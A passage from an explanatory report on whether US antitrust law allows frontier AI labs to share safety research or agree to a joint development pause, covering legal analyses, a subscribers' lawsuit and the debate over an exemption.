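| Agreeing to pause or limit development | Highest, possibly illegal per se | Binding commitments and penalties |

The age and detail of the information matter too. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recommended wider protection for sharing data that is aggregated, anonymised or old enough. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) wanted exchanges of future "innovation plans" to remain "highly suspect". Anthropic would therefore be much safer publishing an August model's loss in December than privately calling OpenAI about the model it plans for next spring.

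### Four ways to arrange a pause

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a lab should pause work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other labs would then pause work on similar models until adequate precautions were in place. Felstead assesses four versions of the scheme.

If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure alone, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement. If the labs sign a contract to pause together, a court could well treat it as an output restriction and condemn it per se. Separate contracts between each lab and the same auditor are easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still oblige its competitors to stop. If a law requires the pause, labs that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

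Commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to work, but they would also increase the antitrust risk. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that these measures would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Labs that agreed to pause to prevent a catastrophe would have some defence. Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to an output restriction if they have little experience of that kind of arrangement, and such a pause would be new to them. They also sometimes apply it if the product could not exist without cooperation. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game.

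But it might still be illegal under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. No court has decided the question for AI labs, but Felstead thinks one might be more lenient with them, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the labs.

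OpenAI's pledge to help a rival that is close to AGI raises a similar problem. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but it would need the rival's consent to start assisting it, and a court might see the arrangement as an agreement to restrict output.

### What existing law protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint research. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their venture can also limit any damages to the actual loss, which in the example above would be $240 million instead of $720 million. If they win, they may recover their legal fees.

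The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so it would probably protect two labs that designed a safety test together. But its guarantee applies only to people making or performing a contract, so an informal exchange between two safety teams might not qualify. The Act also excludes market allocation, agreements that restrict the sale of products, and exchanges of price or sales information that the research doesn't need. Felstead concludes that the Act may not cover a pause.

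Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. Another option is to copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance about the risks of frontier models. It would clearly cover a warning about a jailbreak, but it is less clear whether it would cover an agreement to stop training.

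The Department of Justice and the FTC could also help without new legislation. Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors included "safety zones" for projects the agencies would presume lawful. One zone covered collaborators with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that either would help frontier labs much. If only the five leading developers that Epoch AI tracks counted, two could work together because three others would remain, but a project involving three would leave only two and fall outside the joint research zone.

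The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). They asked for comments on new ones in February 2026 and were still working on them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, and the Mercatus Center asked for more certainty about standards and safety testing.

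European law is more explicit about joint research. A 2023 EU regulation, which Felstead quotes, states that consumers can expect to benefit from such research through better products, quicker launches or lower prices. ICLE, an American research centre, wants US agencies to protect research collaborations with up to 25% of the market and to add a two-year grace period modelled on the EU's. The EU's reasoning about consumer benefits does not fit a pause, which delays new products. But the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks, so labs there share some safety duties without having to agree on them.

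### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they filed in federal court in Northern California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

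The subscribers allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They say most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably to Amodei's essay. They also cite a July statement by senior lab employees about the competitive pressure against slowing down alone. This appears to be the open letter that more than 1,000 frontier AI employees signed, according to the AI Futures Project.

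The subscribers do not object to a lab slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, accepts that AI "could kill us all" but argues that private agreements between powerful companies would make that more likely.

The public evidence for an agreement is weak. Executives who praise a proposal have not necessarily promised one another anything, and none of them announced a date or a limit. The July letter asked the US government to support an international effort, which is the kind of request the subscribers say they accept. The subscribers would also have trouble showing that they lost anything, since METR concluded in November that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Private messages between the companies could make the case much stronger, but the subscribers would probably have to defeat a motion to dismiss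 before they could demand those messages.

By early December there were no public reports of a ruling. Even if the case fails, it shows that a lab can face a lawsuit within a week of publicly discussing a slowdown.

### The argument over a waiver

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem, writing in his essay that the government did not have to take part in safety talks between labs but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not believe it needed to "wait for an antitrust exemption" to begin.

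Each position is reasonable for a different kind of cooperation. A lab can improve its own safeguards, admit evaluators and publish safety findings without an antitrust waiver. Negotiating a joint limit on development, such as the one Altman and Brockman proposed in November, would be much riskier legally without one.

The requests seem to have grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. "Moat-digging" means building barriers that keep competitors out. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

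Congress was divided over an antitrust exemption for AI. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. But Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing in September that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported that most members of a politically mixed panel of antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One expert warned that industries had long used safety to justify standards that reduced competition. Another feared that if agencies accepted safety as an excuse for less competition, companies would ask them to accept many other social goals too. A third preferred regulation to any agreement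 between developers, saying they had already shown that they lacked the incentives to protect the public.

Agency guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Even if the agencies had approved safety talks in August, the subscribers could have sued in September. Guidance would give labs more confidence to share research and test one another's models, but it would not make a binding pause legally safe.

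### Obstacle or excuse

Antitrust law is a poor excuse for not sharing safety research. Labs were already exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum and had tested one another's models without an exemption. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most cooperation of this kind. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

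Felstead believes that uncertainty about antitrust law still discourages deeper cooperation and may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025. Commercial secrecy explains that choice at least as well.

Labs could find out how much antitrust law restricts them by asking the Department of Justice for a business review letter on a specific plan. The department can reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. Felstead's 2025 paper found that frontier labs had not yet tried this, perhaps because an unclear answer could leave them worse off. A favourable letter would not stop private lawsuits or bind the department in future, but a lab that had never asked for one could not easily blame the law for its failure to share a safety test.

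Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a binding pause. A careful lawyer would probably advise a lab not to sign one, given the risk that a court would treat it as illegal per se and award triple damages. The president may be able to get round this with the Defense Production Act, which allows voluntary industry agreements for national defence and can give participants a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions this option only as a subject for further research, and an administration that accuses the labs of trying to shut out competitors seems unlikely to use it for a slowdown.

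A law that imposed the same limit on every lab would avoid the antitrust problem, and labs can lawfully campaign for one. Amodei's November proposals for legislation are therefore legally safer than an agreement between companies. Lobbying for a law also makes it harder for a lab to use antitrust as an excuse, although a lab can still support a law that it expects Congress to reject.

### What an exemption could cost

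Labs could profit from a joint slowdown even if AI posed no danger. Each spends billions of dollars on research partly to stay ahead of the others. If they all agreed to spend less, they could sell their existing models for longer and keep the savings. Their willingness to slow down together therefore does not prove that a slowdown would benefit the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

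Labs might also choose the wrong speed. Gan points out that the common rule in his model is best for the labs, not for society. It leaves out how much customers would benefit from better models, which is a reason to go faster. It also leaves out the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which is a reason to go slower. Under a common rule, customers would wait longer for better models but could use existing ones more. In the model, racing labs have 45% of their compute left to serve customers, compared with about 87% under the rule that delays the finish by at most a year.

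A broad antitrust exemption could remove smaller companies' best legal protection. At present, if the leading labs adopted a safety standard that effectively banned open weights, a small developer of open models could sue, and a court could examine whether the standard was really about safety. Under the exemption, the developer might have no case.

An exemption could be much narrower than that. Congress could require labs to publish any agreement to pause, set an expiry date and let the antitrust agencies ask a court to stop it. It could also leave every agreement about prices or customers open to lawsuits.
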